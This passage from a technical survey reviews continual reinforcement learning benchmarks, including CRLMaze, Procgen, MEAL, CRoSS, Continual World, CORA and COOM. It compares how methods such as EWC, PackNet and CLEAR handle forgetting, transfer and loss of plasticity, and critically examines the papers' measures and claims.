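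A reward trigger would have more trouble detecting a change that doesn't lower reward at first. Lomonaco and colleagues point out that an agent may do well on a new map from the start, then lose its old skill while its reward keeps rising. They suggest also having the network reconstruct the current image or predict the next one, since these tasks may reveal a change in appearance more clearly. *S-TRIGGER* (2019) similarly trains a network to compress what the agent senses. It detects changes automatically, then generates imitation data from earlier environments to mix with the new data. Its experiments included at most two changes, the same number as a CRLMaze scenario.

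A drop in performance doesn't always mean the task has changed. *Hierarchically Gated Experts for Efficient Online Continual Learning* (2024) lists three reasons why a network's error might jump: the task has changed, the sample is an outlier, or training has become temporarily unstable. Its detector sets a threshold from the recent average and variability of the error, so the threshold adjusts to noise. In CRLMaze, the researchers instead set η separately for each scenario, from −50 in Texture to −100 in All. The agent received no signal when the maze changed, but the researchers knew in advance what kind of change it would face.

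In *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Dick, Nath and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward threshold with a statistical test on recent actions, rewards and internal features of the network. When the test indicates a change, the agent tries its stored policies to see whether an old task has returned. But learning also changes the agent's behavior, and therefore its data, so the method switches detection off for the first 50,000 steps of a new task, which would be a handicap in a world that changes often.

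### Training on all the maps at once

For comparison, Lomonaco and colleagues trained an agent on all three maps of a scenario together. This multi-task agent did far better than the best of the four strategies in every scenario. In Object and All, extra practice may explain some of the gap, because the multi-task agent trained for 2,600 episodes and the others for 1,500 in total. In Light and Texture, it trained for only 600 episodes and the others for 900, so the gap there is better evidence that learning the maps in sequence hurts performance.

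The reference score is an average over all three maps at the end of training, and the paper compares it with the other agents' A. Comparing it with their final averages would be fairer and would widen the gap in every scenario except Light, where the naive and fixed-time agents' final averages are higher than their A.

### Which scenario is hardest?

The paper describes the four scenarios as having "incremental difficulty", but Light, the first on the list, had the lowest scores. Averaged over the four strategies, A was 164 in Light, 534 in Texture, 611 in Object and 367 in All. Lomonaco and colleagues explain that dimming the light shortens the distance the agent can see, as well as scaling the brightness of each pixel.

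That cannot be the whole explanation, because All includes the lighting changes and still had higher scores. All also used 500 training episodes per map instead of 300, and higher learning rates. Right after training on M1, no strategy scored more than 334 on it in Light, while every strategy scored above 1,100 in All. Much of Light's apparent difficulty may therefore come from agents moving to the second map before they had finished learning the first.

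Light was also the only scenario in which EWC at fixed times had the highest A. Lomonaco and colleagues suggest that frequent consolidation stabilizes learning. But the fixed-time agent's penalty was also 100 times weaker than that of the agent with known switches, which left it freer to learn. On M3, the fixed-time agent reached 1,106 points and the agent with known switches 615, as one would expect if the stronger penalty restricted learning too much.

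### What three maps can show

Three maps are enough to show that a network can lose a skill when only the maze's appearance changes, but not to measure how forgetting depends on the change, because the order of the maps is fixed and matters a great deal. In Light, the naive agent scored 528 on M2 right after training there and 1,063 after then training on M3, so training on M3 seems to have helped with M2. But after training on M2, and before training on M3, it scored −842 on M3. Running the maps in reverse could have produced a very different forgetting score.

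Such a short sequence also cannot distinguish a loss of plasticity from harder maps. In the All scenario, the agent with known switches scored 1,579, 904 and 758 on the three maps right after training on each. The network may have become worse at learning, the EWC penalties may have held it back, or M2 and M3 may be harder. Training on the maps in every order would help separate these explanations. Because the agent never returns to a map for more training, the benchmark also cannot test whether it relearns an old map faster than it first learned it.

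Lomonaco and colleagues acknowledged that the number of variations was limited and planned to add more maps and a scenario in which the maze changes size. In 2025, Pan and colleagues still listed CRLMaze as four sequences of three tasks, scored only by average performance.

Adding a map takes manual work but little expertise. According to ViZDoom's *Creating a custom environment*, a designer draws the layout from above in a map editor, writes a script for the rewards, and lists the available actions in a text file. Changing only the look of an existing maze should be quicker. The engine cannot represent bridges or buildings with several floors, and it lacks the physics for tasks that involve moving objects or building things.

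Training on sequences of 30 maps would also take about ten times as long as the original experiments, which took more than 40 hours on one machine. Testing on every map after each stage would take 100 times as long, because the number of tests grows with the square of the number of maps. The published code also depends on PyTorch 0.3.1, a long-outdated version of the machine learning library, according to Pervasive AI Lab's *Continual Reinforcement Learning in 3D Non-stationary Environments*.

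*MazeExplorer* (Harries, Lee and colleagues, 2019) generates ViZDoom mazes and wall textures automatically because making maps by hand takes so long. But when the textures were random, standard versions of PPO and A2C could not learn even a maze with a fixed layout. The A2C agents in CRLMaze coped with new textures when each set stayed in place for 300 episodes, so how often the textures change may matter as much as how many there are.

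In CRLMaze, an agent that learned to ignore the lighting and the look of the walls could handle any number of new maps in Light and Texture without learning anything more, because its task would stay the same. COOM, another benchmark built on ViZDoom, changes what the agent has to do.

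## Generating levels and tasks by algorithm

CRLMaze has three maps per scenario, and adding more takes manual work. A program can make maps instead, which is called procedural generation. The designer writes rules for building a level but leaves some choices to a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same level, so researchers can share a million levels by naming a range of seeds.

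*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simple example, CoinRun. The player starts at the far left of a platform game and must reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. The generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then uses it to choose the number of sections, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles. The generator accepts about 4.3 billion seeds.

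### How many levels it takes to learn a game

Cobbe and colleagues wanted to know whether agents learn the game or just memorize levels. They trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply. They then tested them on levels they had never seen. These are the percentages of levels solved by a small network and a larger one:

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
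|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly every level they had trained on but failed a third of the new ones. The larger network almost closed this gap with 4,000 levels, while the smaller one needed 16,000. The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game from the same paper, agents trained on 16,000 mazes still did 12 points worse on new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes.

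In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun. In a game modeled on Frogger, the generator sets the number of lanes and the timing of cars and logs. In another game, it sets a boss's health and the order of its attacks. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on unseen ones.

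*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a 2020 competition, scored on a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible. The winning team scored 0.61 after training on 200 levels per game and 0.77 with unlimited levels, compared with 0.20 and 0.37 for the PPO baseline. The winners tripled the baseline's score on 200 levels, but restricting the levels lowered both scores by about the same amount.

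In another Procgen experiment, Cobbe and colleagues had agents play the levels in a fixed order, moving to the next level each time they finished one. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games. When the order was random, their scores collapsed, because they had learned almost nothing that applied to other levels. Good scores on a short, fixed sequence of tasks can therefore reflect memorization.

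### Variety without change

In the notation M(z), z is the seed. Procgen normally draws a new z for every episode from the same distribution. If we count this draw as part of the start of the episode, the whole game is one stationary process, and a single fixed policy is optimal. Given enough levels and training, agents learn a nearly optimal policy for all of CoinRun and then have nothing left to learn. These suites therefore measure generalization, the ability to handle unfamiliar cases of the same problem.

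Procgen's levels vary, but the process that produces them doesn't change. The environment changes over time only if someone keeps the agent on some levels for a while and then switches it to others. Klein and colleagues nevertheless list Procgen's level generation as an example of environment dynamics that change over time.

*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) used generated levels of CoinRun and a small grid world. Training was divided into ten rounds. In one version, each new round replaced the previous 100 levels with 100 new ones. In another, it added 100 levels to the existing set. All the levels came from the same generator, so later rounds were no harder on average.

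When new levels replaced the old ones, PPO scored lower in later rounds than a network that started each round with fresh weights. When new levels were added to the old ones, earlier training in the grid world helped on the training levels, but the fresh network did better on unseen ones. Juliani and Ash found no collapse in longer runs without switches, whereas the walking ant failed even on a floor with constant friction. Levels can therefore cause a loss of plasticity when they arrive in blocks, even if the same levels make an ordinary stationary problem when shuffled.

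*Fast TRAC* (Muppidi, Zhang and Yang, 2024) gave the agent one level at a time, switching every 2 million steps. In all four Procgen games tested, ordinary PPO did steadily worse as the levels changed. The paper's optimizer, TRAC, pulls the network's weights back toward their starting values and sets the strength of that pull automatically. In three of the games, TRAC collected 1.6 to 3.7 times as much reward as PPO. The paper's average improvement of more than 3,200% comes almost entirely from the fourth game, FruitBot, where PPO's reward was close to zero.

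Individual levels vary widely in difficulty, so reward may fall partly because later levels happen to be harder. Muppidi and colleagues compared TRAC with a freshly reset network only on simpler control tasks, so their Procgen results are weaker evidence of plasticity loss than Juliani and Ash's. CORA, a suite covered in the next section, also includes Procgen games.

### How MEAL builds a kitchen

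*MEAL*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, generates much longer sequences of tasks. Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025) note that most earlier papers trained agents on only 3 to 10 tasks, because longer sequences are impractical with simulators that run on ordinary processors. MEAL runs both the game and the training on a graphics processor. Training on one task for 100 million steps takes about two minutes, and a sequence of 100 tasks takes about four hours.

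The game is Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each task is a new kitchen, which the generator builds as follows:

1. It draws a width and a height and puts up the outer walls.
2. It places one or two each of the pots, onion piles, plate piles and delivery counters on random tiles.
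3. It adds inner walls until obstacles, including the stations from step 2, fill a set share of the interior.
4. It places the cooks on free tiles.
5. It checks that the cooks can make and deliver a soup, if necessary by passing items across a counter. If they can't, it starts again.
6. It removes anything that no cook can reach.

Easy kitchens are 6 or 7 tiles on each side, with a target of 15% obstacles. Medium ones are 8 or 9 tiles with 25%, and hard ones 10 or 11 tiles with 35%. Easy kitchens never get inner walls, which the paper does not mention. They have at most 25 interior tiles, so the target is at most four obstacles, and the stations alone always meet it. Easy kitchens therefore differ from one another only in size and in where the stations and cooks are. Hard kitchens get at least 14 wall tiles, which is often enough to separate the cooks.

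The score is the number of soups delivered divided by the number that an ideal cook could deliver alone, so a good team can score above 1. This makes kitchens of different sizes easier to compare.

### Eight methods, twenty kitchens

Tomilin and colleagues trained the cooks with IPPO, which treats each cook as a separate PPO learner, and combined it with eight ways of handling a task sequence. The table gives the average score over all 20 kitchens at the end of training:

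| Method | Protection for earlier tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| EWC | Penalizes changes to important weights | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Online EWC | The same, but older penalties fade | 1.61 | 1.34 | 1.13 |
| MAS | Like EWC, but judges importance by a weight's effect on the output | 1.28 | 1.07 | 0.81 |
| Online MAS | The same, but older penalties fade | 1.63 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
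| AGEM | Adjusts updates that conflict with stored experience | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| ER-ACE | Replays stored experience, treating old and new data differently | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| PackNet | Reserves part of the network for each task and freezes it | 1.75 | 1.38 | 1.29 |

Fine-tuning, which just keeps training, forgot almost everything. PackNet scored highest at every difficulty and forgot nothing.

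The forward transfer figures are harder to trust. Almost all are negative, but they use the stricter formula from the first section with the maximum score set to 1, so the result changes sign if an agent trained only on the new kitchen scores above 1. EWC's forward transfer on easy kitchens also varies between comparisons, from −0.58 in the main one to +0.20 in two others.

The agents' input includes a label for the kitchen they are in, and the network has a separate output layer for each kitchen. When Tomilin and colleagues tested three methods without separate output layers, scores fell to about a third of what they had been. Removing the label made almost no difference, probably because the agents can see the whole kitchen anyway.

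Separate output layers also limit what the benchmark can measure. The layer for a new kitchen starts untrained, so an agent can't act sensibly there at first, even if it has learned a lot about kitchens in general. Testing agents on unseen kitchens, as CoinRun does with levels, would require a network whose outputs are shared across kitchens.

### From ten tasks to a hundred

Short sequences can favor the wrong method. These are the scores of the two versions of EWC on easy kitchens:

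| Method | 10 kitchens | 20 kitchens | 100 kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Online EWC | 1.55 | 1.61 | 1.45 |

Over ten kitchens the two are about equal, and over a hundred ordinary EWC fails. It never drops an old penalty, so by the hundredth kitchen 99 of them are holding the weights in place. Online EWC instead keeps one running total of how much each weight mattered:

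new total = 0.9 × old total + importance for the latest task

If every task contributes equally, the total can never exceed ten tasks' worth.

EWC most likely remembered the early kitchens and scored low because it could not learn the later ones. Its score is an average over all 100 kitchens, and on a sequence of medium kitchens it stopped improving after about 20. An agent that scored 1.00 on 20 kitchens and 0 on the other 80 would average 0.20, close to EWC's 0.23.

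Tomilin and colleagues appear to have used the same penalty strength for every sequence length, so a weaker penalty might have delayed the failure. Even so, a researcher who chose the penalty strength on ten kitchens would have had no warning of the failure on longer sequences.

The lay summary of *MEAL* on the conference website states that methods which look strong over ten tasks can fail over a hundred. The 100-task comparison supports this well for EWC, but it covers only the two versions of that method. It leaves out PackNet, the best method over 20 kitchens, which would have to divide its network among 100 tasks. The table shows EWC was already well behind at 20 kitchens, so moderately longer sequences would reveal some of these failures.

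Tomilin and colleagues also had a fine-tuned agent go through the same ten kitchens ten times. Its reward on the repeats averaged 20% less than on the first pass, and the share of inactive neurons rose from 41% to 51%. Harder tasks can't explain the decline, because the kitchens didn't change.

Other experiments changed the team. On medium kitchens, raising the number of cooks from two to four increased Online EWC's forgetting from 0.06 to 0.82. Another test kept the layout fixed and paired one learning cook with eight non-learning partners in turn. With fine-tuning, the cook lost the ability to work with each partner almost as soon as the next one arrived. With Online EWC or Online MAS, it retained much more of that ability.

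### CRoSS: tasks by combination

Denker and Gepperth (2026), in *CRoSS*, create tasks by combining a few features instead of drawing layouts at random. Their benchmark runs in Gazebo, a robot simulator that models physics and sensors such as cameras and lidar. Most of its tasks use a small two-wheeled robot:

- In line following, the robot drives along three colored lines and must switch on the right one of six lamps. With six colors and no two neighboring lines alike, there are 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 tracks.
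- In object pushing, the robot approaches an object and must either push it or stop. Five shapes, five colors and six symbols give 150 objects.

A task consists of four tracks or objects, and each new task replaces one of them. Consecutive tasks therefore share three of the four, but by the fifth task none of the original four remain.

Denker and Gepperth tested only standard learning algorithms, with no methods designed to prevent forgetting. For the wheeled robot they used DQN and tracked its score on the first task:

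| Tasks trained so far | 1 | 5 | 10 | 70 | 120 | 150 (pushing: 125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line following, reward per step | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.05 | −0.21 | 0.10 | −0.54 |
| Object pushing, reward per episode | 11.8 | 11.9 | 3.0 | −2.0 | −1.1 | 4.0 |

DQN clearly forgot the first task in both cases. The later ups and downs may be due to chance, because the results are averages of only three runs. Tracking a single task reduces the amount of testing, but it doesn't show whether the robot was still learning new tasks well by the end of the sequence.

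The two sets differ greatly in how their tasks are related, despite their similar descriptions. For line following, Denker and Gepperth chose the correct lamps at random for each track, so the robot can't use one track's lamps to predict the next track's. It has to memorize 300 arbitrary answers, two per track.

In the object-pushing task, only the symbol determines whether a robot should push an object, although the text states that shape and color matter too. The appendix numbers the objects as 30 × shape + 6 × color + symbol and rewards pushing the even-numbered ones. Since 30 and 6 are even, shape and color never affect whether the total is even. A robot that learned to push objects marked #, X or H and leave the rest alone would be right about all 150.

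DQN apparently never learned this rule. Even in the easiest version, where the robot receives the symbol as a separate signal and only has to choose between going and stopping, DQN's score on the first task fell from 13.8 to −1.7. This suggests it was learning about particular objects, much like the CoinRun agents that trained on too few levels.

Realistic physics makes CRoSS slow. Its pushing sequence takes about 30 hours to run at most 1.1 million steps, or roughly ten steps per second. MEAL runs nearly 700,000 steps per second, though on a more powerful graphics card.

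CRoSS also includes a robot arm that learns to reach different points in space. Denker and Gepperth offer a version that calculates the arm's position directly instead of simulating the physics. It cut one experiment from 33.5 hours to 42 minutes and another from nearly 11 hours to 40 minutes. These are speedups of about 48 and 16 times, less than the two orders of magnitude the abstract claims. The fast versions also cover only ten and eight tasks, so they don't speed up the long sequences.

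### More tasks from the same rules

When an algorithm generates the tasks, the hundredth takes no more work to design than the second. Researchers can also test for memorization with levels the agent has never seen, and average results over many random sequences, as in Slippery Ant. CRLMaze uses fixed maps, so it has none of these advantages.

But a generator can vary only what its designer allows it to. Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying task in MEAL always stays the same, and every kitchen it generates serves only onion soup. To broaden the changes, they had to program new ones, such as slippery floors and soups that need between one and five onions. With four such changes combined, Online EWC's score on easy kitchens fell from 1.61 to 1.12.

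The experimenter also still chooses the order of the tasks. In one MEAL experiment, agents that had trained on five easy and five medium kitchens scored 0.65 on the next five hard ones. Agents that had trained only on hard kitchens scored 0.33 at the same point in the sequence. The margins of error overlap, but a difference this large could matter as much as the choice of method. In a world with one endless generated map, such as Jelly Bean World, the order depends on where the agent goes.

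It's also hard to tell how the generated tasks are related. MEAL controls how difficult a kitchen is, but not how much of what works in one kitchen carries over to another. The number of tasks is a poor guide to how much an agent has to learn. In CRoSS, 150 objects reduce to one rule about six symbols, while 150 tracks require 300 separate facts.

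## Putting separate games and robot tasks in a sequence

The most common way to create change is to switch between existing games or robot tasks. The experimenter puts them in a fixed order, trains the agent on each for a set number of steps, and tests it on all of them along the way. As Pan and colleagues point out, this setup is much narrower than the general definition of continual reinforcement learning, in which anything can change at any moment. In a task sequence, often only the rewards and dynamics differ between tasks.

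Sequences take little design work because the tasks already exist. But tasks built for other purposes may have little in common. Critics often object that such a sequence tests whether an agent can keep its skills from interfering with one another, not whether it can build new skills on old ones.

### Atari games in rotation

Later researchers followed the ten-game experiment by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, described in the first section, but settled on six games: Space Invaders, Krull, BeamRider, Hero, StarGunner and Ms. Pac-Man. *CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents in this line of work play each game for 50 million frames at a time and go through the list five times, for a total of 1.5 billion frames. Each game therefore gets 250 million frames, five times as many as researchers normally use to train an agent on one game.

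Rotating through games can also reveal a loss of plasticity. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had agents cycle through ten Atari games, switching every 10, 20 or 50 million frames. Both DQN and Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN, lost plasticity. Because the games repeat, as MEAL's kitchens do, harder tasks can't explain this loss. Forgetting alone can't explain it either, since an agent that had completely forgotten a game should still be able to learn it as well as a new agent.

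Abbas and colleagues also switched among ten modes of a single game, either Freeway or Space Invaders, and saw no loss of plasticity. This suggests that bigger changes do more damage, at least in these two games. But the size of the change can't be the only cause, because the walking ant lost its ability to learn on a floor that never changed.

### Continual World

*Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) was designed to study transfer as well as forgetting, using a sequence of ten related tasks. The tasks come from Meta-World, a collection of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, and include hammering a nail, closing a faucet, pushing an object around a wall and putting something on a shelf. The agent trains on each task for 1 million steps and then repeats the whole sequence, for 20 million steps in total. This takes about 100 hours on an eight-core machine.

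The agent receives 12 numbers, which give the positions of the gripper and the objects. It can't identify its current task from these numbers alone, although an agent with memory might infer the task from its rewards. The experimenters therefore tell the agent which task it is facing, and the network has a separate output layer for each task. On the second pass, every task gets a new output layer.

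All the agents learn with SAC. Most of the methods in the table below also appeared in the kitchen experiments with MEAL. Of the others, L2 pulls every weight equally toward its old value, VCL does something similar with a probability distribution over the weights, and Perfect Memory keeps all past experience and trains on it. Scores are success rates, averaged over the 20 tasks and typically 20 runs. Forgetting here is the drop in success rate from the end of training on a task to the end of the sequence, so the first column is the sum of the next two.

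| Method | Right after training | At the end | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| A-GEM | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| EWC | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| MAS | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| VCL | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 | −0.49 |
| L2 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

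Fine-tuning learned new tasks about as well as PackNet and then forgot nearly all of them. EWC, MAS, VCL and L2 forgot almost nothing, but they learned much less. Ranking the methods by forgetting alone would put L2 level with EWC, even though EWC's final success rate was much higher.

PackNet also beat an agent that trained on all the tasks at once, which scored 0.51, or 0.65 when Wołczyk and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that no task dominated the others. The multi-task score therefore isn't an upper bound in this benchmark. PackNet has to know the number of tasks in advance, though, because it gives each one a fixed share of the network.

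### How much transfer is possible?

To find out how much the tasks could help one another, Wołczyk and colleagues trained an agent on one task, fine-tuned it on a second, and repeated this for every pair. Few pairs showed negative transfer, and where it occurred it was small. They then worked out what a good method should achieve on the full sequence. For each task i, they took the largest transfer from any single earlier task j, and averaged over all N tasks:

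reference transfer = (1/N) · Σᵢ max over j < i of FT(j → i)

This comes to 0.46, more than twice what any method achieved. An agent that combined knowledge from several earlier tasks could in principle do better.

One reason for the shortfall is that the tasks in between interfere with transfer. Wołczyk and colleagues found sets of three tasks, A, B and C, in which training on A helps a lot with C but training on B helps little or even hurts. Agents trained on A, then B, then C got less benefit from A than agents that went straight from A to C. This happened even with PackNet, where the agents could still perform A. Keeping an old skill therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it to learn something new.

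Forward transfer fell on the second pass through the ten tasks, from 0.32 to 0.08 for fine-tuning and from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet. This is surprising because the agents had already trained on every task and should have learned faster. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest loss of plasticity as a possible cause. The new output layers may also have slowed learning, although anything useful in the earlier layers should still have helped.

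Continual World has become a model for later benchmarks, and Denker and Gepperth based one of the robot-arm scenarios in CRoSS on it. But Continual World scores from different papers may not be comparable, because Meta-World's developers later fixed problems in the original tasks' reward functions. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) uses the corrected versions, in which the agent receives 39 numbers instead of 12.

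### CORA: four kinds of sequence

CORA combines four benchmarks that test different abilities:

- Atari uses the six games listed above. Powers and colleagues could afford only two of the usual five passes.
- Procgen has six games, with 5 million frames per visit and five passes, or 150 million frames in total. Agents train on 200 levels of each game, and the test draws on all the levels the generator can make.
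- MiniHack has 15 navigation tasks from the dungeon game NetHack. Agents train on an easy version of each and take the test on a harder one, such as a larger room.
- CHORES has four sequences of three household tasks in a realistic home simulator, with a budget of about 1 million frames per task. In one sequence, the agent puts a hand towel in the bathtub in three different bathrooms.

Agents in CORA use the same output layer for every task. In the video games, they have to recognize the task from the screen, which is easy in Atari and Procgen but harder in MiniHack, where all the tasks use the same graphics. In CHORES, they also receive a picture of their next goal.

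Powers and colleagues compared a baseline, IMPALA, with two versions of EWC and two other methods, Progress & Compress and CLEAR. IMPALA is a learning method that collects experience with many copies of the agent in parallel. Progress & Compress learns each task in one network and then merges the result into another. CLEAR mixes stored experience with new experience and discourages the agent from changing how it responds to the old situations. Unlike EWC and Progress & Compress, CLEAR doesn't need a signal at each task boundary.

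CORA measures forgetting as the drop in an old task's score during training on a later one, divided by the best score the agent ever had on that task. Transfer is the change in the score on a task that the agent has not trained on yet. The table gives averages over all pairs of tasks in the first pass, as percentages of the best score:

| Benchmark and measure | IMPALA | EWC | Online EWC | Progress & Compress | CLEAR |
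|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, forgetting | 23 | 3 | 16 | 18 | 7 |
| Atari, transfer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Procgen, forgetting | 12 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Procgen, transfer | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| MiniHack, forgetting | 3 | – | – | – | 1 |
| MiniHack, transfer | 6 | – | – | – | 5 |

The averages understate forgetting. On Atari, IMPALA lost 38% to 85% of its best score on a game, 62% on average, while it trained on the next one. It usually had little of that score left to lose during later games, and those small changes bring the overall average down to 23%.

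EWC's low forgetting on Atari is also misleading, because EWC barely learned the later games. It finished with 0 points on Hero and 140 on StarGunner, while CLEAR had about 33,600 and 56,400. CLEAR had the highest final score in all six games. Powers and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated passes may have helped CLEAR, because after the first pass its memory can hold experience from every game still to come.

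In MiniHack, even CLEAR learned little on most of the later tasks. Powers and colleagues take this as a sign of lost plasticity, but those tasks may just be harder. Training a fresh agent on each task alone would show which explanation is right, but Powers and colleagues designed their measures to avoid such runs, which would have roughly doubled the computation.

CHORES was too hard for all the methods. An agent needs a return of at least 12 to solve the towel task, but CLEAR's final averages in the three bathrooms ranged from −5.3 to 0.1. With scores this low and only three runs, the forgetting and transfer figures mean very little.

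### COOM: a new look or a new goal

In *COOM* (2023), Tomilin, Fang and colleagues built eight scenarios in ViZDoom and arranged them in two kinds of sequence. In the first kind, the agent always has to find and shoot enemies, but the wall textures, the enemies' size and shape, the camera height and the obstacles vary. In the second, the goal changes as well. The agent may have to hide from enemies, deliver weapons, collect health kits or stay on platforms surrounded by lava.

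Each task lasts 200,000 steps, and the standard sequences have 4, 8 or 16 tasks, with the longest made up of the eight tasks repeated. The agent knows which task it is facing and has a separate output layer for each. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to an SAC agent trained on that task alone until it stops improving. These are the results for the eight-task sequences, averaged over ten runs:

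| Method | New look: score | New look: forgetting | New look: transfer | New goal: score | New goal: forgetting | New goal: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClonEx-SAC | 0.92 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| PackNet | 0.91 | −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| L2 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.71 | −0.04 | −0.32 |
| MAS | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| EWC | 0.76 | −0.04 | −0.55 | 0.65 | 0.05 | −0.38 |
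| Fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| VCL | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| A-GEM | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.23 |

ClonEx-SAC, which stores some old experience and trains the agent to keep imitating it, did about as well as PackNet. Fine-tuning transferred only slightly less when tasks had a new goal than when they had a new look. Tomilin and colleagues attribute most of the transfer to navigation, since an agent that keeps running into walls does badly at almost everything. In the four-task sequences, though, fine-tuning's transfer was 0.32 with a new look and −0.01 with a new goal, so the result depends heavily on which tasks are included.

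The scores need some caution because the paper's formula averages over all of training, including the time before the agent has met most of the tasks. Agents did poorly on new goals until they trained on them, so even a perfect learner would score only about 0.56 on eight tasks with this formula. The published scores must come from a different calculation, perhaps one that uses only the end of training.

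Perfect Memory, which keeps all past experience, worked well in COOM, scoring 0.89 on both four-task sequences, but it failed in Continual World. CLEAR, another replay method, worked well in CORA, so the failure in Continual World is weak evidence against replay in general. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that the failure came from constraining the critic, the part of SAC that estimates future rewards, which is better left free to adapt to the current task.

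COOM also has a sequence of eight harder tasks. In one of them, safe platforms cover 5% of the floor instead of 30%. PackNet did best, with a score of 0.20, and most methods scored below 0.10. Tomilin and colleagues expected harder tasks to be easier to forget, but the agents learned too little for the experiment to test this.

Unlike Abbas and colleagues, COOM found no loss of plasticity when an SAC agent went through a sequence of tasks ten times. But the agent trained for only 100,000 steps on each visit to a task, or at most 8 million steps in all, far fewer than in a single pass through the ten Atari games. The walking ant took more than twice those 8 million steps to fail completely, so COOM's test may have ended too early to show a decline.

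### Learning from recorded human play

In all of these suites, the agent collects its own experience, so a method may do badly because it explores badly. *A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas, 2025) removes this problem by training agents on recordings of people playing. The recordings cover 2,800 episodes in 16 mazes, or about ten hours of play. The mazes differ in which doors are open and whether the player can jump over the blocks. The benchmark has six sequences of four tasks, and some mazes appear twice in the same sequence.

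The agent receives its position, the goal's position and a coarse depth image. One part of its policy picks a waypoint and another picks the actions to reach it, and both learn by imitating the recordings. These are the final success rates, averaged over the six sequences:

| Strategy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Progressive neural networks, which add a new part for each maze | 93.3% |
| A separate policy for each maze, copied from an earlier one and updated | 89.6% |
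| A separate policy for each maze, trained from scratch | 87.7% |
| One policy trained on all the recordings so far | 83.9% |
| One policy with EWC | 72.7% |
| One policy, fine-tuned | 70.7% |
| One policy trained only on the last maze | 65.8% |
| One policy trained only on the first maze | 60.7% |

The last two rows show that the mazes have a lot in common, since a policy trained on just one of them succeeds more than 60% of the time across a sequence. But starting from an earlier policy added only about two points over starting from scratch, partly because policies trained from scratch already reached about 97% in the small mazes. Progressive networks gained more, but they are also larger, so some of the gain may not come from transfer.

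EWC hardly improved on fine-tuning here, even though Kobanda and colleagues picked the best of five penalty strengths for each sequence. They explain that penalties on weight changes work badly when tasks require different actions in similar situations, such as when a previously open door is closed. In Continual World, separate output layers make such conflicts easier to handle.

The recordings make comparisons fairer, because every method learns from the same data. But they also remove part of what makes reinforcement learning difficult. The agent's actions don't affect the data it learns from, so all the change is exogenous and the agent never has to discover for itself what earns a reward.

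### Are the tasks too unrelated?

The objection is most convincing for Atari. Wołczyk and colleagues write that the games lack meaningful overlap, Tomilin and colleagues call them "deeply unrelated", and Powers and colleagues measured almost no transfer between them. But CORA's transfer measure only captures whether practice on one game immediately improves the score on another, so it would be zero even if the agent then learned the second game twice as fast.

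COOM shows that this difference matters. In its sequence with changing goals, agents did poorly on every task until they trained on it, so CORA's measure would have shown little or no transfer. Yet several methods learned the new tasks faster than an agent starting from scratch. CORA's results therefore don't prove that the Atari games are as unrelated as they look, though they may be.

Choosing related tasks doesn't guarantee that agents will build on their skills, either. In Continual World, some tasks, such as unplugging a peg, benefited from almost any earlier training. This suggests that much of the transfer comes from general features of controlling the arm rather than from specific skills. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that they test only this low-level transfer and not whether an agent can combine behaviors. Few if any tasks in these suites meet Khetarpal and colleagues' recommendation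 that harder tasks build on easier ones. An earlier benchmark aimed at higher-level skills by turning a StarCraft campaign into 11 tasks, but Wołczyk and colleagues considered it impractical because it often needed more than a billion frames.

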